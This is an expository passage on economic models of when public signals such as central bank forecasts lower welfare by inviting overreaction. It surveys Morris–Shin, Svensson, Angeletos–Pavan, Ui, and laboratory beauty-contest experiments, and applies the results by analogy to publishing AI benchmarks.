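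Svensson points out that 2r − 1 is always below 1, so a public signal as precise as a private one always beats silence. He regards equal precision as a conservative assumption for a central bank. He adds that silence is not a real option, since people always share some public information already. This lowers the precision needed for an improvement. Suppose that r = 3/4, β = 1 and the existing public information has a precision of 1/16. The loss is then 1.28, and raising the precision to anything above about 0.22 reduces it, whereas beating complete silence would require a precision above 0.5. If the existing public information already has a precision above 1/8, any increase reduces the loss.

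### Does the central bank know more than its readers?

Svensson argues that harm is rare because central banks spend far more on collecting and analysing economic data than any private agent does. It therefore seems very unlikely that their errors have eight times the variance of a private agent's. He cites Christina and David Romer, who found in 2000 that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones.

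The premise compares the central bank with a single private agent, not with the private sector as a whole. In the model, averaging all the private signals would reveal the fundamental exactly, so no official signal could be more precise than that average. But no agent sees all the signals, and β measures the precision of one agent's signal. A central bank can therefore know much less than the market does collectively and still raise welfare by publishing.

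Later studies disagree about how much better the Federal Reserve's forecasts are than private ones. D'Agostino and Whelan found that its staff forecasts had lost much of their advantage since 1991, but kept some of it over the very near term. Ekşi, Orman and Taş (2017) compared the staff with commercial forecasters from 1974 to 2009 and found the staff consistently better at all horizons, although the gap had narrowed at the longer ones. According to a Dallas Fed literature review, Lukas Hoesch, Barbara Rossi and Tatevik Sekhposyan found that the evidence of a strong advantage weakens in recent years.

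None of this weakens Svensson's conclusion much. Even if the lead disappeared, public and private information would be equally precise, and publication would still do more good than harm. Commercial forecasters also use published data, so their accuracy probably overstates how much they know privately. The premise is weaker where officials have no special expertise. Morris and Shin conceded that central bankers know their own intentions very well, but doubted that they are better placed than others to judge the right level of share prices. The studies of central banks do not show whether the publishers of AI indicators know as much as a single AI developer.

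### The reply, and errors that signals share

Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that the hurdle can still be high when r is close to 1, so the case for disclosure is an empirical question that depends on the context. They then examined an assumption that Svensson had not challenged, that the errors in public and private signals are independent.

They doubted this assumption because a central bank both shapes the market's beliefs and learns from them. It watches prices for clues about the economy, but the better it steers opinion, the more prices reflect what it has already said. Morris and Shin (2005) had observed that the dilemma would disappear if the bank were omniscient, since it would then have nothing to learn from prices. A real bank may adopt a flawed conventional wisdom and repeat it with official authority. By analogy, if an organization surveys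 AI researchers about the pace of progress after they have all read its last chart, it may partly be measuring the chart's influence.

Their example has two actors with r = 1/2. Half of each actor's private error comes from a disturbance they share, z, and half from one of its own:

x = θ + ½z + ½ε.

The disturbances all have a variance of one. The central bank can collect two readings of the fundamental, θ. The first is θ + ωz, where ω measures how badly the shared disturbance z contaminates it, and the second is θ plus an independent error, also with a variance of one. The bank can publish its best estimate from both readings or publish only the second. The combined estimate is always more precise.

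| What the bank publishes | Variance of its error | Loss | Loss with ideal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate, ω = 1/2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Combined estimate, ω = 1 | 0.50 | 0.389 | 0.375 |
| Independent reading only | 1.00 | 0.347 | 0.333 |

At ω = 1, the combined estimate is twice as precise as the independent reading, but it leaves the actors further from the truth. Their own signals already contain the shared disturbance, and the combined estimate gives them more of it.

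This is a real objection to judging a public signal by its precision alone, but it has little to do with overweighting. At ω = 1, the two options rank in the same order in the ideal-use column, and by almost the same margin, so actors with no wish to match each other would also prefer the less precise signal. An actor that had its private signal and both of the bank's readings would ideally give the contaminated one no weight. Blending the readings gives the bank its best estimate because it lacks the private signals, but it stops the audience from separating the useful part from the rest.

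Svensson answered in a footnote that ω = 1/2 is the more sensible case. If a bank averaged many private signals, the individual errors would cancel, leaving θ + ½z. Each private signal would then be a noisier copy of the bank's estimate, so actors would be right to ignore their own signals and follow that estimate, for a loss of 0.20. The two policies tie when ω is about 0.81, so the disagreement is over whether the shared disturbance affects the bank's reading more than about 1.6 times as strongly as it affects private ones. Morris, Shin and Tong left the right value of ω open and called for more systematic study.

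This kind of harm occurs only if the error also affects the public signal. If only the private signals share the error, harm becomes rarer. According to a formula in Morris and Shin's appendix, two actors whose private errors have a correlation of ρ treat their private signals as if their precision were (1 − r)/(1 − rρ) times its true value, compared with 1 − r times in the basic model. At r = 3/4, raising ρ from 0 to 1/2 lowers the hurdle for publication from 0.5 to 0.2.

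For AI, this means that if all the developers' internal tests shared a blind spot, that alone would weaken the case against publishing a benchmark. The case against publishing grows stronger if the benchmark uses the same kind of tasks and so has the same blind spot. Developers might then learn more from a small, noisy trial on messier work than from a large, precise test of the familiar kind.

### Changes to the model that move the thresholds

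So far the precision of private signals has been fixed. In practice people pay for private information, and they tend to buy less of it when public information improves, which economists call *crowding out*. Ui (2022), in *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information*, shows that the threshold for harm then depends on how steeply the cost of private precision rises. If each extra unit of precision costs the same, more public information never lowers welfare, whatever r is. If the cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to the precision already bought, more public information can do harm only if r is above 3/4. As the cost curve gets steeper, the threshold falls towards 1/2, its value in the original model.

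The threshold rises because Ui counts the money that people save on their own research as part of welfare. If welfare depends only on how close actions are to the truth, crowding out lowers the threshold instead. In the case where costs rise proportionally, any r above 1/4 is then enough for harm. A government that cared how accurately AI developers judge the pace of progress, but not what they spend on evaluations, would have more reason to worry about public signals than Svensson's thresholds suggest.

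Ui also considers officials who do not know what private information costs and want the best worst-case result. For them, more precise public information is always better. In a companion paper, *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022), people have more freedom in choosing their private information, and more precise public information can lower welfare even when r is below 1/2 and welfare includes what people save on private information.

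The basic model also assumes that everyone watches everyone else equally. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* drops this assumption and finds that a public signal can hurt a group with a small, tightly connected core and a larger periphery that partly follows it. Suppose that two core members put 95% of their weight on matching each other, that each follower puts 20% on matching the core, and that private signals are 19 times as precise as the public one. The core overreacts to the public signal, so followers can stay close to the core only by moving away from the truth. Every follower is worse off than with no public signal, and with seven or more followers the group as a whole is also worse off, even though the paper counts successful matching as a benefit. Harm again requires a poor public signal. In the paper's smallest example, which has one follower, that follower can lose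 only if the public signal is less than about a quarter as precise as a private one.

James and Lawler make the change most favourable to secrecy. They let the central bank both disclose information and use a policy instrument that offsets the effect of the fundamental on everyone's payoff. The bank commits in advance to a rule for responding to its own reading of the fundamental. Private actors know the rule but cannot see the bank's action before they choose theirs. In the published version (2011), they conclude that disclosure is undesirable "regardless of parameter values".

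Under James and Lawler's best policy, the bank keeps its reading secret and responds to it only in part, which leaves private actors a reason to use their own signals. The bank's information affects the outcome through its action, with the right weight, and the actors cannot overweight a signal they never see. When the bank's reading is as precise as a private signal and r = 3/4, the loss is 0.5, the same as with ideal use. If the bank published its reading, the actors would predict its action exactly and adjust to it, and the loss would return to 0.68. This policy works only because the bank can influence the outcome directly. An organization that only publishes AI benchmarks has no such influence, so their argument for secrecy does not apply to it.

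## Whether acting together has value of its own

Morris and Shin's result depends on a judgement about what the group wants. In their model, matching others is a zero-sum contest, so the group gains nothing when its members act alike. Real groups often do gain. Drivers are safer when they all keep to the left, and one driver's safety doesn't reduce another's. In such cases, a signal that everyone sees also helps people coordinate, so it may be right to give it more weight than its precision alone justifies. In their 2006 reply with Hui Tong, Morris and Shin accepted that the case for disclosure depends on how one measures welfare. The thresholds that Svensson examined also assume that coordination has no value of its own.

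### Volatility and dispersion

Angeletos and Pavan (2005), in *Efficiency and Welfare with Complementarities and Asymmetric Information*, offer a way to check whether actors coordinate too much or too little. The *equilibrium degree of coordination* is how strongly each actor responds to the average action it expects, and in Morris and Shin's model it equals r. The *optimal degree of coordination*, r*, is the response that would serve the group best. To find it, Angeletos and Pavan imagine a planner who can tell actors how to use their signals but cannot collect the private signals or pass them around. The planner would give the public signal a weight of

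α / [α + (1 − r*)β],

which is the formula for the equilibrium weight with r* in place of r. If r* is below r, actors rely on the public signal more than is good for the group. If r* is above r, they rely on it too little, even though they may already give it more weight than its precision justifies.

The value of r* depends on how much the group minds two kinds of error. *Volatility* is the variance of the average action around the level it would have if everyone knew the fundamental. It comes from the error in the public signal, which all actors share. *Dispersion* is the variance of individual actions around their average, and it comes from private errors. Relying more on the public signal reduces dispersion at the price of more volatility. After rescaling, the group's expected loss from imperfect information is

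(1 − r*) × volatility + dispersion.

If a group minds volatility and dispersion equally, its r* is zero. If it minds volatility half as much as dispersion, r* is 1/2, and if it minds volatility more than dispersion, r* is negative.

Suppose again that r = 3/4 and that both signals have a precision of 1. Actors give the public signal a weight of 0.8, which produces a volatility of 0.64 and a dispersion of 0.04. With Bayesian weights, both would be 0.25. Without the public signal, volatility would be zero and dispersion 1. Whether the public signal helps therefore depends on how much each error matters to the group relative to the other. Morris and Shin's welfare measure counts them equally, which gives the loss of 0.68 from the earlier table.

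The equal weights follow from the zero-sum contest. Each actor's score depends on being closer to the crowd than others are, so an actor benefits when the others are scattered. In Morris and Shin's payoff, this benefit fully offsets the loss from failing to match, so r* is zero however large r is.

### Investment, speculation and ordinary competition

Angeletos and Pavan apply the comparison to several economies. In one, firms decide how much to invest, and each firm's investment is more profitable when others invest more. The return per unit is (1 − r)θ + r × (average investment), with r below 1/2, and the cost rises with the square of the amount invested. A firm therefore does best by investing an amount equal to the return per unit it expects.

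This is the same best response as in Morris and Shin's model, so the firms use their signals in the same way. But r* is now 2r, because a firm that invests more raises the other firms' returns but ignores that benefit. With r = 1/4 and equally precise signals, the public signal's Bayesian weight is 0.50. Firms give it 0.57, and the planner would give it 0.67. More precise public information always raises welfare in this economy. Since the two economies produce the same behaviour but lead to opposite conclusions about welfare, evidence that people give a public signal more than its Bayesian weight cannot by itself show that the signal does harm.

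In *Transparency of Information and Coordination in Economies with Investment Complementarities* (2004), Angeletos and Pavan first concluded that better private information could lower welfare in this economy when r was above 1/3, because it scatters investment. A year later they noted that this calculation had left out part of the loss. Poorly informed firms respond too weakly to good conditions, which matters because firms in this economy invest too little even with full information. Once they included this effect, better private information also always helped.

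The 2004 paper also describes a case in which public information can hurt even though coordination is valuable. A project costs 1 and pays θ, plus a bonus of 1 if at least half of all agents invest. If everyone knows that θ lies between 0 and 1, investing is worthwhile only if enough others invest, so there are two equilibria, one in which everybody invests and one in which nobody does. When agents also have private signals, there is only one equilibrium if the public signal is noisy, but there can be two if it is precise enough. If agents would settle on the worse of the two, they may be better off with the noisier signal. The harm comes from a precise signal that lets everyone be confident that nobody else will invest, not from agents overweighting the signal.

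Angeletos and Pavan define a beauty contest as an economy in which actors want to match one another (r > 0), the group gains nothing when they do (r* = 0), and full information would remove all inefficiency. Public information can do harm in such an economy for the reasons Morris and Shin gave. Keynes's investors presumably want to match because of some imperfection in financial markets, but Angeletos and Pavan call it an open question how to derive such a contest from a proper description of a market. This leaves a gap in the case against publication, because the harm depends on r* being low and nobody had shown which market imperfection would make it so. Cornand and Heinemann (2006), in *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination*, nonetheless think the assumption that matching has no social value suits financial markets better than the alternatives, because society is better served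 when people value an asset by its fundamentals than by what other traders believe.

Under ordinary competition, by contrast, better information raises welfare, whether it is public or private. Suppose producers choose their output before they know how strong demand will be, and each extra unit of average output lowers the price by b. Output decisions are then strategic substitutes, so r is −b. Angeletos and Pavan show that r* is also −b, so producers already use their signals as the planner would want.

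The mix of private and public information still matters in this economy. If b = 1, replacing private signals with an equally precise public one doubles the loss, because producers who share the same error all make too much or all make too little. When actions are complements and coordination is worth as much to the group as to its members (r = r* = 3/4), the same replacement cuts the loss to a quarter. Angeletos and Pavan see the competitive case as a possible argument for "constructive ambiguity" in central banking, meaning statements that different listeners interpret differently. *Optimal Communication* (Morris and Shin, 2007) describes a related trade-off between how precise a message is and how widely a group shares the same understanding of it.

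The answer also depends on whose welfare counts. If only the producers' profits mattered, r* in the competitive economy would be −2b. A cartel of producers would want to rely on public information even less than competing producers do, while the public as a whole would be content with how competing producers use it.

### When matching counts as a benefit

*Heterogeneous Information and the Welfare Effects of Public Information Disclosures* (Hellwig, 2005) works out the consequences in a full model of price-setting. Firms set prices before they know the money supply, and each sees one private and one public signal about it. Each firm wants to stay close to its competitors' prices, so it gives the public signal more weight than the signal's precision justifies.

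Price differences that come only from private errors reduce welfare in this economy, because buyers switch to whatever happens to be cheap and some firms produce too much while others produce too little. Better public information can make total output more volatile, as Morris and Shin argued, but it also brings prices closer together. Hellwig proved that the gain from closer prices always outweighs the harm from added volatility.

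The planner in Hellwig's model would want firms to follow public information more closely than they do. Suppose that r = 3/4, that a 1% price rise reduces a firm's sales by about 5%, and that private signals are as precise as all the public information combined. Firms then give public information a weight of 0.80, while the planner would choose 0.95. A firm that acts on its private signal makes the general price level harder for others to predict, and it doesn't take this effect into account. At these values, slightly better private signals would lower welfare, which is the reverse of Morris and Shin's result.

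Woodford (2005), in *Central Bank Communication and Policy Effectiveness*, written for the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole symposium, also considered a version in which society values coordination. The simplest such version deletes L̄ from Morris and Shin's payoff, so that one actor's gain is no longer another's loss. Everyone's choices stay the same, but r* rises from zero to 2r/(1 + r), or 6/7 when r = 3/4. Actors who give the public signal a weight of 0.80 now rely on it too little, because the group would do best with 0.875. More precise public information then always helps. *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information* reaches the same conclusion for networks in which everyone cares equally about matching others, however strongly they care.

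Coordination does not have to be worth as much to the group as to its members for the harm to disappear. In a general version of the model, Hellwig shows how far private and social aims must diverge before better information can hurt. Translated into r and r*, more precise public information can lower welfare only if r* is below 2r − 1. The same algebra shows that publishing nothing beats publishing only if α/β is below 2r − 1 − r*. For r = 3/4, where actors give an equally precise public signal a weight of 0.80, the results are as follows:

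| Optimal degree r* | Best weight on the public signal if α = β | More precision hurts if α/β is below | Silence is better if α/β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 0.80 | never hurts | never better |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | never hurts | never better |
| 1/4 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1.50 |

When r* is 1/2, actors clearly rely on the public signal too much, yet publishing it never leaves the group worse off. A critic of publication therefore has to show that the group gains little from coordination, not just that it gains less than its members do. The group in the last row minds volatility twice as much as dispersion. For that group, publishing nothing is better than publishing even a signal as precise as a private one, so Svensson's reassurance about equally precise signals no longer holds.

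These thresholds assume that actors would choose the right action if they knew the fundamental. If they would not, better information can do harm even when no one wants to match what others do. Angeletos and Pavan give the example of investors who respond to their own return, which differs from the return to society. If the two returns are only weakly related, better information of either kind helps investors pursue the wrong goal more accurately.

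Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, modelled a business cycle in which coordination is worth as much to society as to firms. Information therefore helps when changes in technology or tastes drive the cycle, but it can hurt when changes in monopoly power or labour-market distortions do. Using existing estimates of the size of these shocks in the American economy, they found that technology mattered enough for more information to raise welfare.

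### When only the average action counts

Morris and Shin also considered a welfare measure that makes public information look worse than in their main model. It applies to a central bank that wants average activity to match the fundamental and does not care how individual actions scatter around that average. A government that cared only about the total testing done by five AI developers would be in a similar position, because one developer's excess could make up for another's shortfall.

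If n actors each give their private signal a weight of k, the expected squared miss of their average action is

k²/(nβ) + (1 − k)²/α.

Only the private term shrinks as the number of actors grows. Suppose there are five actors, with r = 3/4 and α = β = 1. In equilibrium k is 0.2, so the private errors contribute 0.04/5, or 0.008, and the public error contributes 0.64, for a total loss of 0.648. Without the public signal, the actors would follow their private signals alone (k = 1), and the loss would be 0.2. Publishing a signal as precise as each private one therefore more than triples the loss.

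The wish to match accounts for most of this damage but not all of it. With Bayesian weights, each actor would give the public signal a weight of one half, and the loss would be 0.3, which is still worse than with no public signal. One half is the right weight for someone with two equally good readings, but the group has six, five private and one public, so each should get a weight of one sixth. If the actors gave the public signal that weight, the loss would fall to 0.167, and publication would help a little.

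This measure sets a high standard for publication. With five actors and r = 3/4, a public signal improves the average action only if it is more than 4.5 times as precise as a single private signal. Even with r = 0, it has to be more than three times as precise. In Morris and Shin's main model, which has infinitely many actors, no imperfect public signal could improve the average action, because the average of the private signals would already equal the truth.

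That last result shows how much the argument depends on independent private errors. Morris and Shin called the example "rather simplistic" for this reason. Suppose half the variance of each private error comes from a disturbance common to all five actors. Averaging cannot remove that part, so the loss without a public signal rises from 0.2 to 0.6. With the public signal, the loss is about 0.56, so publication now helps slightly. Publishing and withholding the signal lead to about the same loss when the correlation between private errors is 0.46.

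This reversal requires a public signal free of the common disturbance. If the public error has a correlation of 1/4 with each private error, the loss with publication is about 0.69, and not publishing is better again.

### Telling only part of the audience

Cornand and Heinemann propose an option between telling everyone and telling no one. They keep Morris and Shin's welfare measure but let a central bank release its signal to only a fraction P of the actors, while the rest rely on their private signals.

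An actor who receives the signal knows that many others have not, so it is less useful for predicting the average action. The actor therefore behaves as if its coordination weight were rP instead of r, and gives the public signal a weight of

α / [α + (1 − rP)β].

A smaller audience reduces overweighting without making the signal less precise, but fewer people benefit from its information about the fundamental. Cornand and Heinemann find that the best fraction of people to inform is (α + β)/(3rβ), or everyone if that number is above one.

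In the earlier example, a published AI score had a quarter of the precision of developers' internal tests. With r = 3/4, the loss was 1.25 under full publication and 1 without the score. Under the formula, five ninths of the actors should see the score. Those who see it give it a weight of 0.30, which is less than the 0.50 under full publication but still more than the 0.20 its precision justifies. The loss falls to about 0.92, lower than with full publication or no publication.

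Limiting the audience helps only a little when the public signal is better. If the public signal is as precise as a private one and r is still 3/4, it is best to tell eight ninths of the actors, but this lowers the loss only from 0.68 to 0.67. Cornand and Heinemann recommend telling everyone whenever r is at most 1/3 or the public signal is at least twice as precise as a private one. They also show that a central bank that chooses its audience in this way should always make the signal as precise as it can.

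The averages don't show that informed actors do better than uninformed ones. In the example with the published score, an informed actor's expected squared distance from the average action is about 0.56, compared with about 1.11 for an uninformed actor. Informed actors also come closer to the truth. Since the matching contest is zero-sum, part of their advantage comes at the expense of the uninformed. A central bank, as a public authority, would probably find this hard to defend even if the total loss were smaller.

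Cornand and Heinemann suggest several ways to limit an audience, including selected newspapers, speeches without a broadcast and meetings with a few banks. But information leaks, because journalists repeat it and people may infer it from prices or from what informed traders do. Cornand and Heinemann reply that traders in a beauty contest have to act while prices are still moving, so whatever they later infer from prices comes too late to use. They also argue that information passed on informally is less likely to become common knowledge.

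Traders have less incentive to leak the signal than one might expect, because sharing it gives up an advantage. Cornand and Heinemann show that no informed trader would want everyone to have it. Traders who would gain from spreading it further have a reason to distort it towards their own position, so listeners should trust a leak less than an official statement. But when the public signal is more precise than private ones, insiders would prefer an even smaller audience than is best for the group, and banks with close ties to the central bank might lobby for one.

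Sending each actor a separate copy of the signal with a little noise added would not solve the problem, because every copy would still contain the central bank's original error, and actors who knew this would still use their copies to predict one another. An official who wanted to limit the audience would also have to estimate how widely the news would spread after its release, and Cornand and Heinemann leave open how to measure this.

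The proposal also has no benefit if coordination is worth as much to the group as to its members. In that case, r* equals r, and actors who all see the signal already use it as the planner would want. Hiding it from some of them cannot improve on showing it to everyone, because a planner who wanted them to ignore it could tell them to.

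## How people weigh and gather information in experiments and markets

Every calculation so far assumed that people give a public signal its equilibrium weight. In laboratory versions of the game with equally precise signals, people give the public signal more weight than the private one, as Morris and Shin predicted, but less than the equilibrium weight. The shortfall can be large enough to change the welfare results.

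### A beauty contest in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely tell from field data how much weight people give a public signal, because they cannot see people's private signals. In an experiment, they can provide both. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, gave both kinds of signal to 288 people, most of them students, in 18 sessions in Strasbourg.

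In each round, a computer paired the participants at random and drew a secret number between 50 and 450, which served as the fundamental. Both members of a pair saw the same hint, which lay within 10 of the secret number. Each also saw a private hint, drawn from the same range and equally precise, and knew which hint was shared. Each then chose a number and lost points according to its squared distance from the secret number and from the partner's choice. The weight on the partner's choice was r. With r = 0 only the secret number counted, with r = 1 only the partner's choice counted, and with r = 0.25 the secret number counted three times as much as the partner's choice. Participants earned about €24 on average for an hour and a half.

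When the two hints are equally precise, the equilibrium weight on the public hint is 1/(2 − r), so a person with no wish to match others (r = 0) should give each hint a weight of one half. *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2015) also reports a result for r = 0.75, from sessions added later.

| Coordination weight r | Predicted public weight | Observed, main sessions | Observed, control sessions |
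|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.66 | – |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Except at r = 0, these averages come from the second half of the rounds, when participants had some practice. At r = 1, the theory allows any rule that both players share, and 1.00 is the limit of its prediction as r rises to 1.

When participants had no reason to match each other (r = 0), they weighted the two hints about equally, as they should. The weight on the public hint rose with r, but by less than theory predicts. At r = 0.5, the predicted weight is 0.17 above the Bayesian weight, but participants in the main sessions added only 0.06. At r = 0.25, they added so little that their behaviour did not differ significantly from that at r = 0 in one of the statistical tests. Thirty rounds of practice did not move them closer to the prediction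 in either case.

Playing a different game first had some effect. Participants played the pure matching game (r = 1) before the mixed one in the main sessions and after it in the control sessions. At r = 0.5, those who had already played the matching game began with a public weight of 0.59, against 0.52 for the others, though the gap narrowed later. Cornand and Heinemann attribute the gap to the order of play, since people seem to learn during a session that the shared hint is the better guide to what others will do. If investors learn in the same way, those who have often seen benchmark results move the market may give such results more weight than newcomers do, but nobody has tested this.

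In the pure matching game, the private hint is useless and both players would do best to ignore it. Only one of the 24 groups did so completely. In the control sessions, pairs who saw only the shared hint earned about 92 of a possible 100 points a round. Pairs who also had private hints earned 88, a difference that could easily be chance, while pairs with only private hints earned 10. The less experienced players in the main sessions, who had both hints, earned 77. Cornand and Heinemann say they cannot tell whether a useless private hint does harm, because the players differed in experience, but they cite a separate experiment by Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer in which it did.

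### Level-2 reasoning

One explanation is that people think through only a few rounds of what others will do. A *level-1* player reports a best estimate of the fundamental and ignores that the partner has also seen the public signal. A *level-2* player chooses the best response to a level-1 player, a *level-3* player the best response to a level-2 player, and so on. As the level rises, the weight players put on the public signal converges to the equilibrium weight.

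In the earlier example of a developer whose internal tests are as precise as a published figure, with r = 3/4, a level-2 developer gives the published figure a weight of 0.69 instead of 0.8. It takes into account that its rivals have read the figure, but not that they will give it extra weight because they expect everyone else to.

Level-2 reasoning fits the averages fairly well. It predicts a weight on public information of 0.69 at r = 0.75, where participants chose 0.66, and 0.75 at r = 1, where they chose 0.77. At r = 0.25 and r = 0.5, their weights were slightly below even the level-2 predictions of 0.56 and 0.63.

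However, few individual participants used the level-2 weight. At r = 0.75, about 22% used level-1 weights and another 22% fell between levels 1 and 2. Only 8% used the level-2 weight, and 3% used the equilibrium weight. One in eight ignored the private hint entirely, while 14% relied mainly on it.

Another explanation is that people misjudge what others believe. Cornand and Heinemann asked participants to estimate both the secret number and their partner's estimate of it. The correct weight on the shared hint is 0.5 when estimating the number and 0.75 when estimating the partner's estimate. In the control sessions, where the question came early, participants used 0.49 and 0.57. They estimated the secret number well but underestimated how much the shared hint would influence their partner's estimate.

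A developer with a published reading of 10 and an internal reading of 4 should expect the others' estimates to average 8.5. If it weighted the two readings as the participants did, it would expect about 7.4.

This error accounts for only part of the shortfall. Cornand and Heinemann calculated how much weight players would put on public information if they made the error but otherwise reasoned without limit. In 22 of the 24 groups, the actual weight was even lower than that. The summary of the published version, *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2013), nonetheless emphasizes the misjudgement of other players' beliefs. Misjudged beliefs and limited reasoning both imply that the higher-order expectations that drive Morris and Shin's result are weaker in real people than in the model.

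### Why level-2 players always gain from better public information

Suppose that everyone in Morris and Shin's original game reasons at level 2. The public signal then gets a weight of

[α / (α + β)] × [1 + rβ / (α + β)].

The first bracket is the Bayesian weight, and the second is always below 2. A level-2 player can therefore never give the public signal twice the weight it deserves, whereas in equilibrium the multiple can approach four when r = 3/4. The expected loss is

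1/(α + β) + r²αβ / (α + β)³.

The first term is the loss under ideal use, and the second is the cost of overweighting. With r = 3/4 and β = 1, the two kinds of player compare as follows:

| Precision of the public signal, α | Weight at level 2 | Loss at level 2 | Loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 1.33 |
| 1/4 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.25 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
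| 1 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

At level 2, the loss falls whenever the public signal becomes more precise. Cornand and Heinemann prove that this holds for any r below 1 and any precision of the two signals. The difference from equilibrium is greatest when the public signal is very imprecise. A small increase in its precision would then bring a gain if people weighted the signals ideally, but they overweight the public signal. At level 2, this overweighting offsets a share r² of the gain, or 56% when r = 3/4. In equilibrium, it offsets (r/(1 − r))² times the gain, or nine times the gain for the same r.

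In the running example of the published AI score, where α/β is 1/4, publication raised the loss from 1 to 1.25 in equilibrium. If the developers reasoned at level 2 instead, publication would lower the loss from 1 to 0.87.

Public information can become harmful again at level 3 and above, where people begin to allow for the extra weight that others put on the public signal. According to Cornand and Heinemann, improving a poor public signal can then lower welfare if r is above about 0.6. Publishing the signal is worse than withholding it only if private signals are more than 1.6 times as precise as the public one. In the AI example, level-3 developers would have a loss of 0.98, so the score would barely help them.

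Real groups contain a mixture of levels, and Cornand and Heinemann warn that even a small share of equilibrium players could make public information harmful if everyone else reasoned at level 1 or higher. When they simulated the mixtures they had observed, more precise public information always helped. But this result depended largely on participants whose weights fit none of the levels. Without them, more precise public information was again harmful when r was above 3/4 and private signals were more than 20 times as precise as the public one. That is an extreme case, so the simulations still support publication, though less strongly than the proof for level 2 suggests.

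Limited reasoning also changes some results on other policies. In equilibrium, it was best to disclose the AI score to only five ninths of the actors. At level 2, the formula in Cornand and Heinemann gives 96%, so restricting disclosure is hardly worthwhile. James and Lawler's case for secrecy still holds, because a central bank that can itself offset the fundamental still does better if nobody else reacts to its information.

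If coordination is valuable to the group, as in Woodford's version, level-2 players give their private signals too much weight. Better public information then always helps, but better private information can do harm when r is above about 0.6 and private signals are less than three times as precise as the public one.

### Misjudging how good a signal is

The experiments behind these welfare results all used two equally precise signals, while the theoretical case against publication concerns a public signal that is much less precise than the private ones. *The predominant role of signal precision in experimental beauty contest* (Cornand and Baeriswyl, 2014) varied the precision of the public signal. Its 108 participants in Lyon played in groups of six. The private signal was always within 10 of the secret number, and the public signal was within 5, 10 or 20 of it, depending on the stage. In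 every round, participants first estimated the secret number, with no incentive to match the others, and then chose an action in a beauty contest.

| Largest possible error of the public hint | Correct weight in the estimate | Observed weight in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.36 |

Participants gave the better hint more weight, but not nearly enough. The correct weights are so extreme because hints with hard limits on their errors can rule out some values. Even the simpler rule of weighting by precision would give the worst public hint a weight of only 0.2. Participants therefore substantially overweighted a poor public signal even before the wish to match others played any part.

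In the beauty contest, ten groups played with r = 0.85. Their average weight on the least accurate public hint, which had four times the error variance of the private hint, ranged from 0.47 to 0.80, compared with a prediction of about 0.4. A person who gave this public hint a constant weight above 0.4 would, on average, end up further from the secret number than by using the private hint alone. All ten groups' averages exceeded 0.4, so the public hint probably reduced welfare by Morris and Shin's measure.

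The ratio of precisions here is the same as for the published AI score. At a weight of 0.6, the score would raise the loss from 1 to 1.6, which is worse than in equilibrium. The reassuring result for level-2 players assumes that they know how precise each signal is. The participants here knew this from the rules but still weighted the poor signal badly. Readers of AI indicators usually aren't told how precise the indicators are. Cornand and Heinemann accept that publication may be harmful when people already overestimate an imprecise public signal.

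People make the opposite error with very precise public signals, using them too little. The wish to match others then pushes them in the right direction. Cornand and Baeriswyl conclude that misjudged precision matters more than overreaction caused by coordination. If this also holds for AI, publishing honest error margins might help somewhat, but the participants in Lyon misjudged precision even though they had exact margins.

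### When public information replaces private research

In the experiments described so far, everyone received private signals for free. Outside the laboratory, people have to pay for them, so better public information can crowd out private research.

In Ui's model, each person decides how much private precision to buy, knowing how precise the public signal will be. The value of one more unit is

(1 − r)² / [α + (1 − r)β]².

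People buy private precision until this value falls to its price. If the price per unit is constant, α + (1 − r)β must stay constant, so each extra unit of public precision displaces 1/(1 − r) units of private precision. If people have no wish to match one another, the displacement is one for one and they end up as well informed as before. With r = 3/4, each extra unit displaces four. The displacement is larger when people want to match because a public signal is more useful than a private one for predicting one another.

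Suppose that r = 3/4 and that a unit of private precision costs 0.04 in payoff units. If the public signal has a precision of 1, each actor also buys private precision of 1, and the average squared distance from the fundamental is 0.68. If the public signal's precision rises to 1.25, the actors stop buying private information, and the average squared distance increases to 0.80.

The actors are still better off by the measure of their own payoff. It gives the distance from the fundamental a weight of only one quarter, so that part of the loss rises from 0.17 to 0.20. They also save the 0.04 they used to spend on research, so their total loss falls from 0.21 to 0.20. This is why better public information never lowers welfare in Ui's model when the price is constant, whatever r is.

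The saving matters less when each further unit of private precision costs more. People then cut back less sharply, because the units they keep are the least costly, and the harm from overweighting public information can outweigh what they save. As noted in the discussion of welfare, harm becomes possible for r above 3/4 if the price of another unit rises in proportion to the precision already bought. The threshold is 2/3 if the price rises with the square of that precision. Officials who do not know the costs and want to guard against the worst case should assume a constant price per unit, because of all the cost curves that would lead people to buy a given amount, that one has the highest total cost.

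The case for publication is weaker when people can shape their private information freely instead of choosing only how much of one standard signal to acquire. *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition*, Ui's companion paper, assumes that the cost of a private signal depends on how much it reduces uncertainty. It proves that better public information then reduces the total amount that people know if and only if their actions are complements. This is why, as noted earlier, public information can do harm in a beauty contest even when r is below 1/2.

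But publishing nothing is never the best policy in this version. When public information is very poor, people spend an inefficient amount on gathering their own information, and a slightly better public signal always helps. The best policy may be to publish a signal of limited precision.

A respected public index might crowd out AI developers' private information by leading them to run fewer evaluations of their own. If it did, the price of evaluations and how that price rises would matter as much as the coordination weight. These results are theoretical, and none of the experiments here let participants pay for more precise private information.

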